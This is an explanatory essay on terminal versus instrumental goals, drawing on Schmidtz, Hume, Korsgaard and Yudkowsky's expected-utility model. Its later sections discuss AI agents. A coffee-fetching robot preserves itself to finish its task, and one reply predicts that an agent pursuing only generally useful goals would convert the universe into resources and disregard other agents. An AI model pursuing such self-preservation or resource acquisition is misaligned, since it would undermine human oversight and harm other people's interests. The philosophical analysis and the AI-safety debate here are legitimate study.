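# Whether terminal goals can be judged as means to other goals

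## Terminal goals, instrumental goals and the question between them

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants only because it expects that goal to bring about something else it wants. An agent here is anything that has goals and acts on them. Philosophers also use an older term, "final end", for a terminal goal. Most writers accept that people have goals of both kinds, but they disagree about whether an agent can judge a terminal goal the way it judges a means, by asking what the goal does for the other things it wants.

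According to a common view in economics and decision theory, terminal goals cannot be judged as means to other goals. An agent simply has them, and reasons from them. Critics reply that people regularly question their goals, drop some and adopt others, and can often say why. The disagreement is partly real and partly comes from using one phrase for several different claims.

### One run, three kinds of end

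In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) distinguishes kinds of ends using the example of a person who wakes up wanting to go for a two-mile run. If she only wants to be out running, the run is a terminal goal. If she wants to run to be healthy, the run is an instrumental goal, because health is a later effect of it. If she wants some aerobic exercise, running two miles is itself getting exercise, not a cause of it. Schmidtz calls this a constitutive end, meaning an end that is either a way of achieving a further end or part of achieving it. For example, putting on a suit is a way of being well dressed, and putting on a tie is part of putting on a suit.

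People can be mistaken about instrumental and constitutive ends in different ways. If a runner runs for her health, she can be mistaken about a medical fact, since the running may be ruining her knees. If she runs as a form of exercise, she needs to know whether a two-mile run counts as aerobic exercise, and after that she is choosing among forms of it. In Schmidtz's example, she considers a stationary bicycle, which might be easier on the knees or quicker but might also wake the neighbours.

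One run can fit all of these categories, which Schmidtz says outright do not exclude one another. The runner can love running, want the health it brings and count the run as her exercise for the day. A rough way to check whether running is a terminal goal for her is to suppose she learns that it does nothing for her health. She would stop if health were her only reason, but if she also loved running she would continue, perhaps less often, because running was a terminal goal for her as well as a useful one.

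Some wants fit none of the three descriptions. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, describes a man who values his wedding ring for its association with his marriage. He values it for the sake of something else, but not for anything it brings about. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, adds the example of a miner who values a canary as a sign of safe air. A runner who keeps to her late father's route for his sake is similar. So a goal that is not a means is not necessarily terminal.

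### Hume's regress

The best-known argument that reasons for wanting must stop somewhere comes from Hume's *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, the first appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man answers that he wants to keep his health, and that he wants health because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason for hating pain. He might instead say that he needs his health for his work, works to get money, and wants money as a means to pleasure. Hume calls it absurd to ask for a reason beyond that. He argues that the chain of reasons cannot go on for ever, so "something must be desirable on its own account".

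Hume offers this as the last of five considerations for a wider thesis, that moral judgement depends on sentiment and not on reason alone. He then says that we use reason to discover what is true and to find the means to happiness, while the impulse to act comes from appetite or inclination. Later writers usually conclude more bluntly that we can choose means by reason but not ends. Schmidtz uses Bertrand Russell's 1954 version as his epigraph, in which reason "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends". Long before Hume, Aristotle seems to have denied that we deliberate about ends, although Cammack (2013) reports that many scholars insist he never denied it.

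Scholars also dispute whether Hume held the blunt version. Piper's *Hume on Rational Final Ends* traces to Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* the view that acting rationally means satisfying one's desires, whatever they are, as efficiently as possible. Because that view counts some plainly irresponsible or unstable behaviour as rational, many Hume scholars have tried to show that he didn't hold it. They point to his remarks on the calm passions and on a "steady and general view" that corrects the biases of a person's desires.

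The regress argument supports a weaker claim than the slogan. If reasons for wanting something can neither go on forever nor form a circle, then every chain of them ends in something the man wants for its own sake. (Hume gives no separate argument against circles, such as a runner who runs to stay healthy and wants to stay healthy so that she can run.) The argument doesn't show how many such ends there are, and Hume himself counts virtue as one, alongside pleasure and the avoidance of pain. It also doesn't show how something became a terminal goal. The man can name no further end for which he avoids pain, but this is a fact about his reasons for avoiding it now. He might still have had reasons for acquiring a terminal goal, or have reasons for getting rid of one. This hardly matters for pain, because nobody chose to hate it, but people do sometimes set out to acquire a love of running.

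Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, treat it as an open question whether the norms of practical reasoning help us reflect critically on our ends or are exclusively instrumental. Hardly anyone doubts that taking suitable means to one's ends is part of being rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), some philosophers have argued that it is the whole of practical rationality. Christine Korsgaard argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that it cannot be, because nothing requires us to take the means to our ends unless some principle directs us to adopt certain ends. Without such a principle, a runner who does not want to get up when her alarm goes off could satisfy the rule of taking the means to her ends just as well by ceasing to want her health as by getting up to run. If Korsgaard is right, there are standards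 for ends, but it does not follow that those standards consist in usefulness to other ends.

### Utility and expected utility

Decision theorists express the division between ends and means in numbers. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given the action. The agent calculates the expected utility of each available action and chooses the action with the highest.

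Suppose the runner assigns a utility of 10 to a morning with a good run, 4 to a quiet morning at home and −30 to a morning that ends in a sprained ankle. On a dry path, she thinks the chance of a sprain is one in ten. Going out then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = 6, which is more than 4, so she goes. On an icy path, she thinks the chance is one in five. The expected utility of going out is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2, so she stays in. She wants a good run just as much in both cases, and going out has a lower expected utility on the icy path only because she thinks a sprain is more likely.

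In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and rationality, uses this contrast between the utility of outcomes and the expected utility of actions to argue for a sharp distinction between terminal and instrumental values. No step in the calculation would let the runner discover that 10 was the wrong number. Schmidtz quotes the decision theorist Resnik making a similar point, that individual decision theory recognises no distinction, moral or rational, between the goals of being a sadist, making a million dollars and being a missionary. Anyone who thinks agents can reason about their terminal goals has to explain where that reasoning would enter the calculation.

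### Three claims and a trade-off

A person who says that a terminal goal can serve other goals may mean any of three things:

1. A terminal goal also has effects on other goals.
2. An agent can adopt a terminal goal because having it serves other goals.
3. An agent can revise a terminal goal because it fits badly with other goals.

Writers often treat these three claims as one, but each can be true of the runner without the others. Suppose she has loved running for as long as she can remember. The first claim is true of her because running keeps her blood pressure down and makes her late for work. The second and third are false because she never took up running for the sake of anything else, and no amount of lateness would make her love it less.

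In a different version of her history, she retires, finds her days empty and wants something to care about. She joins a running group hoping to come to love the sport, and after some months she does. She adopted this terminal goal because having it would give her something to care about. If running neither helps nor hinders her other current goals, and she would still love it no matter how badly it came to fit with the rest of her life, then only the second claim holds.

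To illustrate the third claim alone, suppose she notices that she badly wants to beat her friends in races, a wish she did not adopt for any purpose. She also wants to be someone who does not measure herself against her friends. Then an injury ends her racing, so the wish to win no longer affects what she does or gets. The two goals still fit badly because of their content, and for that reason she works at letting go of the wish to win and eventually loses it.

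An argument for one of the claims therefore doesn't establish the other two. Showing that running lowers blood pressure doesn't show that the love of running is a means to anything. A defender of the sharp distinction can accept the first claim without giving up the distinction, since a utility function assigns a number to the whole outcome, including both the run and the blood pressure. The second claim depends on the difference between adopting an end (coming to have it) and pursuing it (acting on it). The reasons for the two can differ, as they did for the retired runner. Schmidtz would call the runner's earlier wish for something to care about a maieutic end, which is an end achieved by coming to have other ends. The third claim is the hardest to fit into the arithmetic above, because revising a terminal goal changes the utility function, which the calculation treats as fixed.

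An ordinary trade-off is different. The runner loves both running and Saturday mornings with her daughter, but this Saturday she has time for only one, and she chooses her daughter. Neither goal was a means to the other, and she has not revised either, since she runs again the next week when her daughter is away. In terms of utility, she compared two outcomes and chose the one with the higher value, without changing the value she assigns to either. If many such mornings led her to ask whether she should still care about running at all, and she then gave it up as a goal, that would be a revision, and the third claim would apply.

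In a more extreme example, Yudkowsky wants to save his sister's life but would not give her penicillin if her recovery would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. He seems right that her life is still a terminal goal for him. He rejects as contrary to common sense the argument that it never was one because he wants her to live only on condition that no black hole follows. Giving up a goal because its consequences would be too bad does not make that goal a means to something else. Similarly, the runner's willingness to give up a run for her daughter's sake is no evidence that she ran for her daughter's sake.

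### Wanting a thing for its own sake and its being good in itself

Many writers use "intrinsic" where others say "terminal". The EA Forum's *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value*, for instance, gives "terminal value" as another name for intrinsic value and contrasts it with instrumental value. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that this pairing mixes up two distinctions. Final and instrumental goods differ in how people value them, for their own sake or for the sake of something else. Intrinsic and extrinsic goods differ in where their goodness comes from, the thing itself or some other source. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen observe in *A Distinction in Value* (1999) that traditional moral philosophers did not separate the two distinctions, because they equated valuing a thing for its own sake with valuing it for the properties it has in itself.

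Korsgaard's well-known example is a mink coat. People who want one will not exchange it for a plastic parka that keeps out the cold better, and they may list it among the things they have always wanted, next to travel or peace of mind. They value the coat as an end, but whatever goodness it has is extrinsic, because it depends on how human bodies respond to cold and on economics and symbolism. Running may well be similar, in that it may be good for the runner only because she enjoys it. Someone who confuses the distinction between ends and means with the one between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness will conclude that running is merely a means to pleasure for her. Korsgaard counts that inference among the serious consequences of the confusion.

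Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, argues that the example fails. If the coat is valuable as an end partly because it is useful against the cold, then its value derives from the value of something else, and each of the main accounts of final value rules out value derived in that way. He thinks such things have sentimental value instead. However, his argument is about what a coat is worth, while whether a goal is terminal depends on what an agent wants, and these can easily differ. Langton describes a miser who wants money for its own sake, although money is only useful, and a child who values a tattered teddy bear for its own sake, although it has no value at all. Even if Tucker is right about the coat, a person can have it as a terminal goal. Calling a goal terminal describes how someone wants it, without praising it. Schmidtz similarly defines ends as the things we do pursue,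 and leaves aside whether we ought to pursue them.

### Four positions

Yudkowsky holds that terminal and instrumental goals differ in kind, and that instrumental goals are only a shortcut for working out which actions lead to the outcomes an agent wants. Schmidtz holds that an agent can adopt a terminal goal as a means to some other end and then pursue it for its own sake. A third view is that agents properly judge all their ends, including terminal ones, by what they must give up to pursue them and by how well the ends fit together. A fourth view is that no goal is terminal by nature and no sharp line divides the two kinds.

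## The case that the distinction is sharp

People rarely mix up means and ends while they are acting. Someone who wants chocolate puts her car keys in her pocket to drive to the supermarket. If she hears that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, she takes the keys out again and orders a chocolate pizza. Yudkowsky opens with an example like this because he thinks people get confused mainly when they talk about goals in the abstract. He writes that humans are "experts at planning, not experts on planning". English adds to the confusion because a man can use the verb "want" both for saving his sister's life and for giving her penicillin.

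### From a definition in English to a model

Yudkowsky first tries to define the two kinds of value in ordinary words. Instrumental values are desirable strictly on condition of their expected consequences, and terminal values are desirable without that condition. In his example, he wants to give his sister penicillin because he expects it to cure her pneumonia. If he expected it to kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it from her.

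The black hole example defeats this definition because it shows that even his wish to save his sister depends on what he expects to follow. Read literally, the definition makes her life an instrumental value, along with almost everything else people want, since one can nearly always imagine a consequence bad enough to outweigh a good thing. He therefore stops trying to define the terms in English and describes a simple decision system in which terminal and instrumental values are separate types, like whole numbers and decimals in a programming language that never converts one into the other.

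The system has four parts:

1. A list of possible outcomes: his sister lives, or she dies.
2. A list of possible actions: he gives her penicillin, or he does not.
3. A utility function, which assigns 1 to the outcome in which she lives and 0 to the outcome in which she dies.
4. A conditional probability function, which states how likely each outcome is given each action.

| Action | Chance that she lives | Chance that she dies | Expected utility |
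|---|---|---|---|
| Give penicillin | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 |
| Do not give it | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 |

The system picks the action with the higher expected utility, so he gives her the penicillin.

In this model, outcomes do not lead to further outcomes, so the black hole causes no difficulty. "She recovers and the Earth survives" and "she recovers and a black hole swallows the Earth" are two separate entries on the list, each with its own utility. Suppose he assigns minus one million to the recovery with the black hole, and thinks penicillin has a one in 100,000 chance of causing it. That chance lowers the expected utility of giving penicillin by about 10, so he withholds it, even though the ordinary recovery still has a utility of 1.

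Yudkowsky does not offer this as a practical method, since a plan usually takes many steps and a list of every possible sequence of acts would be far too long. A human planner rules out at once every plan that begins with shooting herself in the foot, but the simple model cannot group those plans. One commenter added that nobody evaluates whole futures. For example, a man who gives his sister penicillin does not usually consider that some of it will pass into the sewage and encourage resistant bacteria. Yudkowsky accepts the simplification because he thinks complicated cases easily obscure a distinction that is clear in a simple one.

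### The mother who dies for her son

The utility of an outcome and the expected utility of an action are different quantities, just as wind speed and temperature are, even though all of them are expressed as numbers.

Yudkowsky uses this difference against a philosopher who holds that everyone is selfish. The philosopher says that a mother who helps her son really wants the belief that he is doing well, because the belief makes her happy. If this claim about her utilities were true, she would be indifferent between a future in which her son is well and one in which she only believes that he is. It would also be odd for her to die pushing him out of the path of a truck, since she would not be there to enjoy the belief. The philosopher replies that even then she acted on the feeling of importance she attached to the decision.

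Yudkowsky calls this a "type error". The philosopher started with the utilities the mother assigns to outcomes but switched to the expected utility of her action. In the model, every agent, selfish or not, takes the action with the highest expected utility, so the fact that the mother ranked her action highest doesn't show which outcomes she wanted.

He adds that to save her son, the mother has to imagine him alive. The imagining takes place in her head, but she imagines her son alive, not herself imagining it. If she cared only about her own belief, a convincing lie would satisfy her as much as a rescue would.

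A more careful egoist could say that the mother foresaw a life of unbearable grief and preferred having no states of mind at all. That is a claim about outcomes, so it avoids the type error, and one would have to test it against what mothers actually do and say. Yudkowsky's argument shows that one popular defence of egoism is empty, but it doesn't show that egoism is false.

So far the model separates outcomes from actions, which leaves a gap in the case for a sharp distinction because many instrumental goals are not actions. Money in the bank and a full tank of petrol are states of the world, just as a living sister is.

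### How instrumental values disappear and come back

Yudkowsky points out that the simple model contains no instrumental values. If a man throws a rock to knock an apple off a branch, the model includes the throw as the action and the apple on the ground as the outcome, but not the rock's flight or the breaking of the stem.

Instrumental values come back once someone has to work out how likely an action is to lead to each outcome, because that requires a network of causes in which events lead to other events. Suppose that some state B tends to lead to C however B comes about. An agent that wants C can then plan in two stages, first finding a B that leads to C and then an action that leads to B. For the runner, B might be standing at the start of a good path. It leads to a good run whether she gets there by car, by bus or in a friend's van, so she can make getting there a goal and settle the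 details later. B has instrumental value, and C may be something the utility function counts directly or another step towards something else.

On this account an instrumental value is a shortcut in planning, and an agent should drop it wherever the means would not lead to the end as it usually does. A driver wants to get into her car so that she can drive to the shop, but she would not tear off the door with a steam shovel to get in. Yudkowsky thinks that people who forget this in philosophical discussion begin to treat instrumental values as independent of the goals they serve. For example, they argue that a creature that cared only about spreading its genes would starve unless it also had a terminal value for eating. It would eat anyway, because starving creatures leave few descendants, just as a driver opens her car door without having a terminal value for opening doors.

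*Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the same reasoning to a robot that fetches coffee. The robot can step out of the way of a truck without fearing death, because it knows that it can't deliver the coffee if it is crushed. If destroying itself were the best way to get the coffee delivered, it might do so more readily than a human would.

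Instrumental values therefore depend entirely on beliefs, as long as the utility function stays the same. If Yudkowsky came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia and that going without it is the cure, the 0.9 and the 0.3 would swap and he would withhold the drug from his sister, but her life would still count for 1. He applies the same distinction to moral disputes. Two people who disagree about whether banning guns reduces crime may both want less crime, and evidence could settle their dispute. He doubts that a dispute about female circumcision is a factual one about how to treat women fairly or make them happy.

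A commenter objected with the example of a chess program, which looks a certain number of moves ahead and scores the positions where it stops. Those positions are "terminal" only because the program stops there. Human life has no final position, so perhaps a terminal value is just where a person stops calculating, and all values are instrumental. Another commenter replied that in Yudkowsky's sense only wins, losses and draws are terminal for a chess player. The score of any other position is an estimate of how likely it is to lead to one of those.

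The reply works for chess, where the rules determine what counts, but it works less well for human life, which has no such rules. But the objection also depends on the assumption that whatever counts for its own sake must come last, which the model doesn't require. For example, a good morning run can add to the value of the runner's day even though the day continues after it.

### A goal with two sources of value

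The model also allows for goals that are both terminal and instrumental, such as a run for someone who loves running and wants to be healthy. Suppose her utility function gives a weight of 1 to enjoying the run and 2 to health. The enjoyment is part of the run, not a later effect. An hour's run gives her 1 unit of enjoyment and an expected 0.5 units of health, so it is worth 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, half of it terminal and half instrumental.

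A runner might value a run at 2, half for its own sake and half for her health. If she learns that running does nothing for her health, the instrumental half disappears and the run is worth 1. All of penicillin's value comes from what it leads to, so if it turns out to cure nothing, it is worth 0. The distinction is therefore between sources of value, and one thing can have value from both.

This example also shows why it can be hard to tell from outside which goals are terminal. Suppose an hour on a stationary bicycle bores the runner but gives her an expected 0.8 units of health, so it is worth 1.6. She runs while she thinks running is healthy, but switches to the bicycle once she learns that it isn't. An observer might conclude that she had run only for her health, although she values running for its own sake exactly as much as before.

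The division into halves depends on the two contributions adding up. If the runner cared about enjoyment only as part of a healthy life, neither contribution would have a fixed value apart from the other. The run could still be worth 2 to her, but there might be no single answer to how much of the 2 was terminal.

Yudkowsky concedes that human brains do not separate the two sources. "We should ban guns" and "we should save lives" do not feel different in kind the way sight and sound do. A woman who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may need a moment to realise that she wants less crime for the sake of people's lives and happiness. Her opponent may value freedom for its own sake or for what it leads to, or may not know which. People probably do not even remember how they came to value something. They can question themselves with hypothetical dilemmas, but Yudkowsky warns that these are often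 misleading.

A commenter on the post suggested how the mixture might arise. If a meal is worth 1 to a creature in immediate satisfaction, eating it also has value because it keeps the creature alive for later meals. If the chance of getting each later meal is half the chance of getting the one before, those meals add 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, which comes to 1, so the first meal is worth 2 in total. Working this out every time would take too long, so the brain does it once, stores the total as though it were a terminal value, and seldom recalculates. Such a brain might keep treating an hour's run as worth 2 for months after the news about health.

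Given this concession, the model shows only that an agent could keep terminal and instrumental values strictly separate, and what the agent would gain by doing so. Whether any human does this, even unconsciously, has to be tested by experiment.

### Roko Mijic's proposal

Some goals, such as gaining more energy and knowledge, usually help an agent achieve whatever it ultimately wants. In 2008 Roko Mijic, who often commented on Yudkowsky's posts, called such goals "universal instrumental values" and suggested that we adopt them as terminal values.

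Philosophers have drawn up lists of things that are good in themselves. The one Mijic discussed, by William Frankena, includes life, health, pleasure and knowledge. Such a list looks suspiciously like a record of what one species evolved to care about. A different species might produce a different list, and neither species could show the other that it was wrong. Mijic therefore wanted a standard rooted in reality itself, and usefulness to nearly every possible agent seemed to offer one.

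A commenter on Mijic's blog objected that agents with opposed aims would not want the same things to happen. For example, an agent that wanted to maximize suffering and one that wanted to maximize pleasure would each want power for itself and not for the other. Mijic replied that he meant each agent considered in isolation. He also said he would not build such a new idea into an AI's goals. He was trying to formalize transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their present limits.

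Yudkowsky replied in *Invisible Frameworks* (22 August 2008) that no goal is universal, since for any button there could be an agent that wants above all not to press it. But he is willing to grant Mijic that most possible agents would press a button that gave them free energy.

Yudkowsky's main objection is that goals useful to nearly every agent become pointless when pursued for their own sake. Nearly every agent benefits from being able to travel, but an agent that made travel a terminal goal for that reason would drive around with no destination. Yudkowsky suspects that Mijic missed this because he considered only candidates that already appeal to people, such as creativity. Another commenter suggested a harsher candidate, destroying all agents with rival goals, but someone else replied that this is so demanding that agents usually have better things to do.

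Yudkowsky also accuses Mijic of counting expected utilities twice. Suppose a box of chocolates has a utility of 1 and driving to the shop has a 0.9 chance of getting it. The drive then has an expected utility of 0.9, which already accounts for all of its value. If the agent's utility function also assigns 0.9 to driving, the total becomes 1.8, and the drive is still worth 0.9 on a day when the shop has no chocolate.

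In the rest of his reply, Yudkowsky questions Mijic's reason for wanting the change. He imagines creatures called Pebblesorters, who care only that every heap of pebbles contains a prime number of them. If they learn that 91 is 13 times 7, they will stop approving of heaps of 91. Mijic would ask why anyone should care whether a heap is prime. Yudkowsky thinks Mijic should also have asked why anyone should care whether a goal is useful to most agents. If an agent that wanted only to make paperclips learned that most agents travel, it would see no reason to change its goals. Humans find universality attractive because they evolved to feel that a good argument should persuade anyone. If that feeling may guide our choice of values, then the equally human feelings that favour health and happiness may guide it too.

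Mijic later concluded that the criticism was largely correct. To find universality compelling, he wrote, is itself a preference that one can reject.

The exchange does not settle whether an agent can ever have a good reason to adopt a terminal goal. The retired runner who set out to love running expected the love itself to give her something to care about. Mijic's reason was that travel or energy is useful to almost everyone, but these things are just as useful to an agent that wants them only as means. Yudkowsky's objection about the aimless driver therefore does not apply to the runner.

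### How argument can change a terminal value

Yudkowsky accepts that people seem to change their terminal values after moral argument. His standard example is slavery. People once gave the lives of slaves no value and later came to value them, and many now think their ancestors were mistaken. If a terminal value is simply an entry in a utility function, it is hard to see how it could be a mistake.

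In *The Meaning of Right* (2008) he starts by observing that reasons run from effects back to causes. If a child is tied to a railway track and a switch will stop the train, it is right to flip the switch. If a string flips the switch, it is right to pull the string, and if a button pulls the string, it is right to press the button. Asked why the child should live, some people point to a further effect, such as that she may grow up to be a scientist, but that only raises the next question. Even an endless chain of such answers would not explain why one should follow that chain rather than another, which strengthens Hume's regress. When people reach something they value for itself, however, they go on to argue about general rules, such as whether every child's life is worth saving.

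Yudkowsky explains that he uses "right" to stand for a very large calculation that he could never write out. It covers whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else. It also includes the arguments that would persuade him if he heard them. His present values approximate its result. He says that he doesn't really have "present terminal values", because he is not a consistent maximiser of expected utility.

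On this account, a good moral argument corrects an estimate. If a woman adds up a column of figures and gets 4,190, then checks her work and gets 4,210, she has changed her answer, but the sum was 4,210 all along. In the same way, people who came to value the lives of slaves were getting closer to what their own moral calculation already implied.

This lets Yudkowsky distinguish persuasion from tampering. If someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, he might do it, but killing would not become right, because the pill would change him without changing the calculation.

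It also lets Yudkowsky keep terminal and instrumental values apart. Someone can argue that slaves' lives matter without showing that freeing slaves is useful for anything. She can appeal to other things her listeners already care about, such as fairness, and ask whether they can really leave slaves out. Yudkowsky accepts that people can examine any of their moral feelings in light of the rest and reject it. In his example, a man who takes his disgust at interracial marriage as a moral intuition can describe the feeling and set it beside the consideration that a marriage between two consenting people hurts nobody. This comes close to saying that an agent can revise a terminal goal because it fits badly with the agent's other goals, but Yudkowsky does not suggest that the goal was a means to them.

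In the 2007 model, an agent can look up its utilities. A drawback of the 2008 account is that nobody knows the calculation that fixes their own values, so the line between terminal and instrumental values may be sharp without anyone being able to say exactly where it is. The account also needs the arguments to lead to a definite result. If a man's final values would depend on which of two arguments he heard first, there may be no single result for his present values to approximate. Yudkowsky seems aware of this risk, since he speaks of his ideal morality only to the extent that such an extrapolation is coherent.

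### Instrumental goals all the way up

Yudkowsky sees instrumental goals as conveniences that a powerful enough planner could do without. John Wentworth and David Lorell agree that instrumental and terminal goals differ, but argue in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025) that instrumental goals have valuable features of their own.

In one thought experiment, an agent's only goal is to bake one chocolate cake. It does not mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But it has no cocoa powder, and while it is getting some, a melted oven or a broken egg would matter a great deal. Getting cocoa is an instrumental goal, and it comes with unstated constraints against spoiling the other things the cake requires.

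Baking a cake in a restaurant comes with more constraints. A chef who cares only about the restaurant's long-term success bakes a cake because a customer has ordered one. She doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will want, so she avoids wasting ingredients or ruining tools. Other chefs are working beside her, so she puts the eggs back where the others will look for them. She keeps the counters clear because almost every dish needs counter space.

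Wentworth and Lorell think this chef shows much of what AI researchers call corrigibility, roughly an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down and to keep them informed of what it is doing. They then ask whether a mind needs a terminal goal at all. Perhaps one could build an agent whose highest goals were themselves instrumental. Such an agent would avoid interfering with the things that nearly every agent needs, so it would mostly stay out of everyone's way.

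Max Harms, who posts as Raelifin, replied that the chefs cooperate because they share an end. Two agents that know they want the same thing will naturally keep each other informed, whether or not their goals are instrumental. He predicted that an agent built only to pursue generally useful goals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and he saw no reason it would respect agents with other ends.

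The authors replied that Harms had the wrong picture of the agent. It would work under the constraints that recur when many different large goals are broken into parts, rather than hoard useful things. If building robots everywhere would interfere with other agents' plans, those constraints would forbid it. Harms restated the idea in his own terms. An agent that builds factories in order to make paperclips can protect its larger goal by checking each step against that goal, or by keeping every step small, local and reversible. An agent without a larger goal can use only the second method. The authors accepted this restatement. Harms still expected such constraints to be either too easy to get around or so strict that the agent could hardly act. A corrigible agent unsure whether a step goes too far can ask the person it works for, but an agent with only constraints may have nobody to ask.

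Other commenters tested the restaurant example. One pointed out that a head chef who closes the restaurant for renovation helps the restaurant but prevents the other chefs from cooking or earning. Another noted that the constraints on a chef do little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches. A third recalled a camping trip on which a friend played loud music in the woods at night, and his companions thought it disturbed nobody because they weren't counting the squirrels and pigeons. In law enforcement and war, an agent also has reason to hide its plans from its opponent and obstruct the opponent's plans. These examples suggest that an agent pursuing instrumental goals is friendly to others about as far as it is concerned for them, and that this concern has to come from a source other than those goals.

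One respondent questioned whether terminal and instrumental goals are different kinds of thing. The respondent pictured goals as points joined by arrows, each leading from a goal to whatever the agent wants it for. Terminal goals are the points with no arrow leading out. An agent without terminal goals would then have only loops, wanting A for the sake of B and B for the sake of A. In Yudkowsky's model, such an agent would have nothing to enter in its utility function. Every action would have the same expected utility, so the agent would have no reason to choose one over another.

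Wentworth and Lorell's agent does have such reasons, because it prefers actions that leave other agents' plans intact. But it could not name a further goal that this preference serves, so staying out of others' way would be its terminal goal by the ordinary definition.

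## The case that a terminal goal can be adopted for the sake of other goals

Yudkowsky's penicillin model starts with a utility function already filled in, while Schmidtz is interested in how it gets filled in. He describes a teenager called Kate who has no idea what she wants to do with her life but would like to have goals, and in particular to settle on a career. She concludes that becoming a surgeon would give her the career she wants, so she goes to medical school. She has various reasons for wanting to be a surgeon, but she also comes to want it for its own sake, much as someone might run just to be out running.

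According to Schmidtz, Kate has chosen a terminal goal as a means to something else. If he is right, Russell was wrong to say that reason has nothing to do with the choice of ends. Schmidtz tries to show this using only means-end reasoning, which he calls the narrowest conception of rational choice. He does not think it is the only kind of rationality.

### Adopting an end and pursuing it

Kate's wish to settle on a career is a maieutic end, one she achieves by coming to have other ends. The word refers to midwifery. People sometimes say that Socrates taught like a midwife, helping students give birth to knowledge they already had in rough form, and Schmidtz thinks we give birth to terminal goals in a similar way. Wanting someone to love and a student's wish to settle on a subject are also maieutic ends. Schmidtz reminds his readers how anxious many of them were when choosing a subject. They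 hardly knew what they wanted, but they preferred settling on something to leaving that part of their lives empty.

Kate's choice of surgery in order to have a career differs from going for a run in order to get some exercise, although in both cases a vague end requires a specific choice. The runner is getting her exercise for as long as she runs, but Kate finished choosing a career when she decided on surgery, so she is no longer choosing one when she sits in an anatomy lecture.

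Schmidtz distinguishes adopting an end from pursuing it. People can pursue a terminal goal for its own sake even if they adopted it to serve some other purpose they had at the time. He therefore rejects the objection that if Kate took up surgery in order to have a career, she must want it only as a means.

A more careful objector could say that adopting something as a terminal goal means regarding it as good in itself, so its goodness must be the reason both for adopting it and for pursuing it. Schmidtz answers that a definition cannot settle whether the two reasons coincide, because that is a question about human psychology. His example is his own love of writing. Developing it may have enabled him to get a job at a research university, and he may even have known, when he began, that good things happen to people who love to write. If he could pursue the goal only for the reason he adopted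 it, he would lose all desire to write on the day he retired, which he doubts anyone will find plausible.

People sometimes choose an end because they expect their attitude toward it to change. A student who feels lukewarm about every subject may choose philosophy because she expects to come to see studying it as good in itself. Her reason cannot be love of philosophy, since she does not love it yet.

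People often acquire a terminal goal without deciding to at any one moment. They come to love someone, for example, by spending time with them and getting used to caring about what makes them happy. Other goals aren't chosen at all, as when Kate finds herself gripped by the wish to play jazz guitar. Schmidtz still calls her goal rational "in some sense" if acquiring it served another goal she had at the time. This is a generous use of "rational", because it includes lucky accidents that turned out to be useful. But his main argument doesn't depend on this usage, since he only needs some terminal goals to be chosen.

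### The surgeon who wants prestige

Suppose instead that Kate becomes a surgeon only for the prestige. If she stops caring about prestige, she has no reason to remain a surgeon, just as a driver has no reason to go to the shop once she stops wanting chocolate.

The Kate who wanted a career also loses her earlier goal, but by achieving it. Once she has settled on surgery, she no longer has the goal of settling on a career, and she regains it only if she rejects surgery and longs for something new. This loss does not weaken her reason for practising surgery, because by then she practises it for its own sake.

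Schmidtz contrasts Kate's choice of surgery as a career with a case in which the person has to keep the further end. Someone might be healthier if she ate broccoli for the taste than if she ate it for her health. Her health would then give her a reason to make eating broccoli a terminal goal, but she would lose that reason if she stopped caring about her health. Kate's reason for choosing surgery does not depend on her continuing to look for a career.

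Schmidtz grants that Kate still values having a career, but he distinguishes valuing something from having it as an end to pursue. He values his car while it is parked, but he would have to pursue it only if the parking brake failed and it rolled down the hill. Similarly, Kate values having a career but already has one, so she pursues the particular goals that make it up.

Schmidtz admits that some people go on treating their careers as a means, for example to making money or keeping busy, but his argument requires only that some people come to value theirs for their own sake. This makes it hard to refute, since a critic would have to show that nobody has ever come to love a line of work they took up because they needed to do something.

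### Choosing well among ends

Medicine, space flight and jazz would all satisfy Kate's wish for a career, so she cannot use that wish to choose among them. Schmidtz therefore introduces a broader maieutic end, finding something to live for. Settling on a career is one way to achieve it, and choosing a spouse is another. Kate can achieve this broader end to different degrees, unlike the end of settling on a career, so she can compare careers by how much each would give her to live for. Schmidtz thinks an end gives someone something to live for to the extent that pursuing it makes her feel she is doing something important. Although this feeling is subjective, it is a matter of fact whether she has it.

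By this standard, a less important end can be the better one to adopt. A woman may think ending world hunger matters more than coaching children's football, yet have more to live for as a coach, because the larger task leaves her overwhelmed and frustrated. The standard also does not favour having as many ends as possible, since someone who rushes from one half-hearted project to the next may end up with less to live for.

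Some cases are easy to judge. Kate enjoys the guitar for its own sake, but her friends all find her playing intolerable, so it will never give her the sense of competence that surgery does. Bob thinks being high on drugs is good in itself, but a drug habit would make him less able to pursue goals and less inclined to care about them, and other people could no longer depend on him.

A harder case is a chess grandmaster who may find chess supremely important partly because his devotion to it has withered his capacity to care about anything else. He is as satisfied as he can be, but he might have had more to live for if he had chosen differently. Schmidtz is cautious about such judgements and mentions the mathematician Paul Erdős, who had no wife, job or home and lived out of a suitcase and a plastic bag, but published around fifteen hundred papers and lived to be eighty-three.

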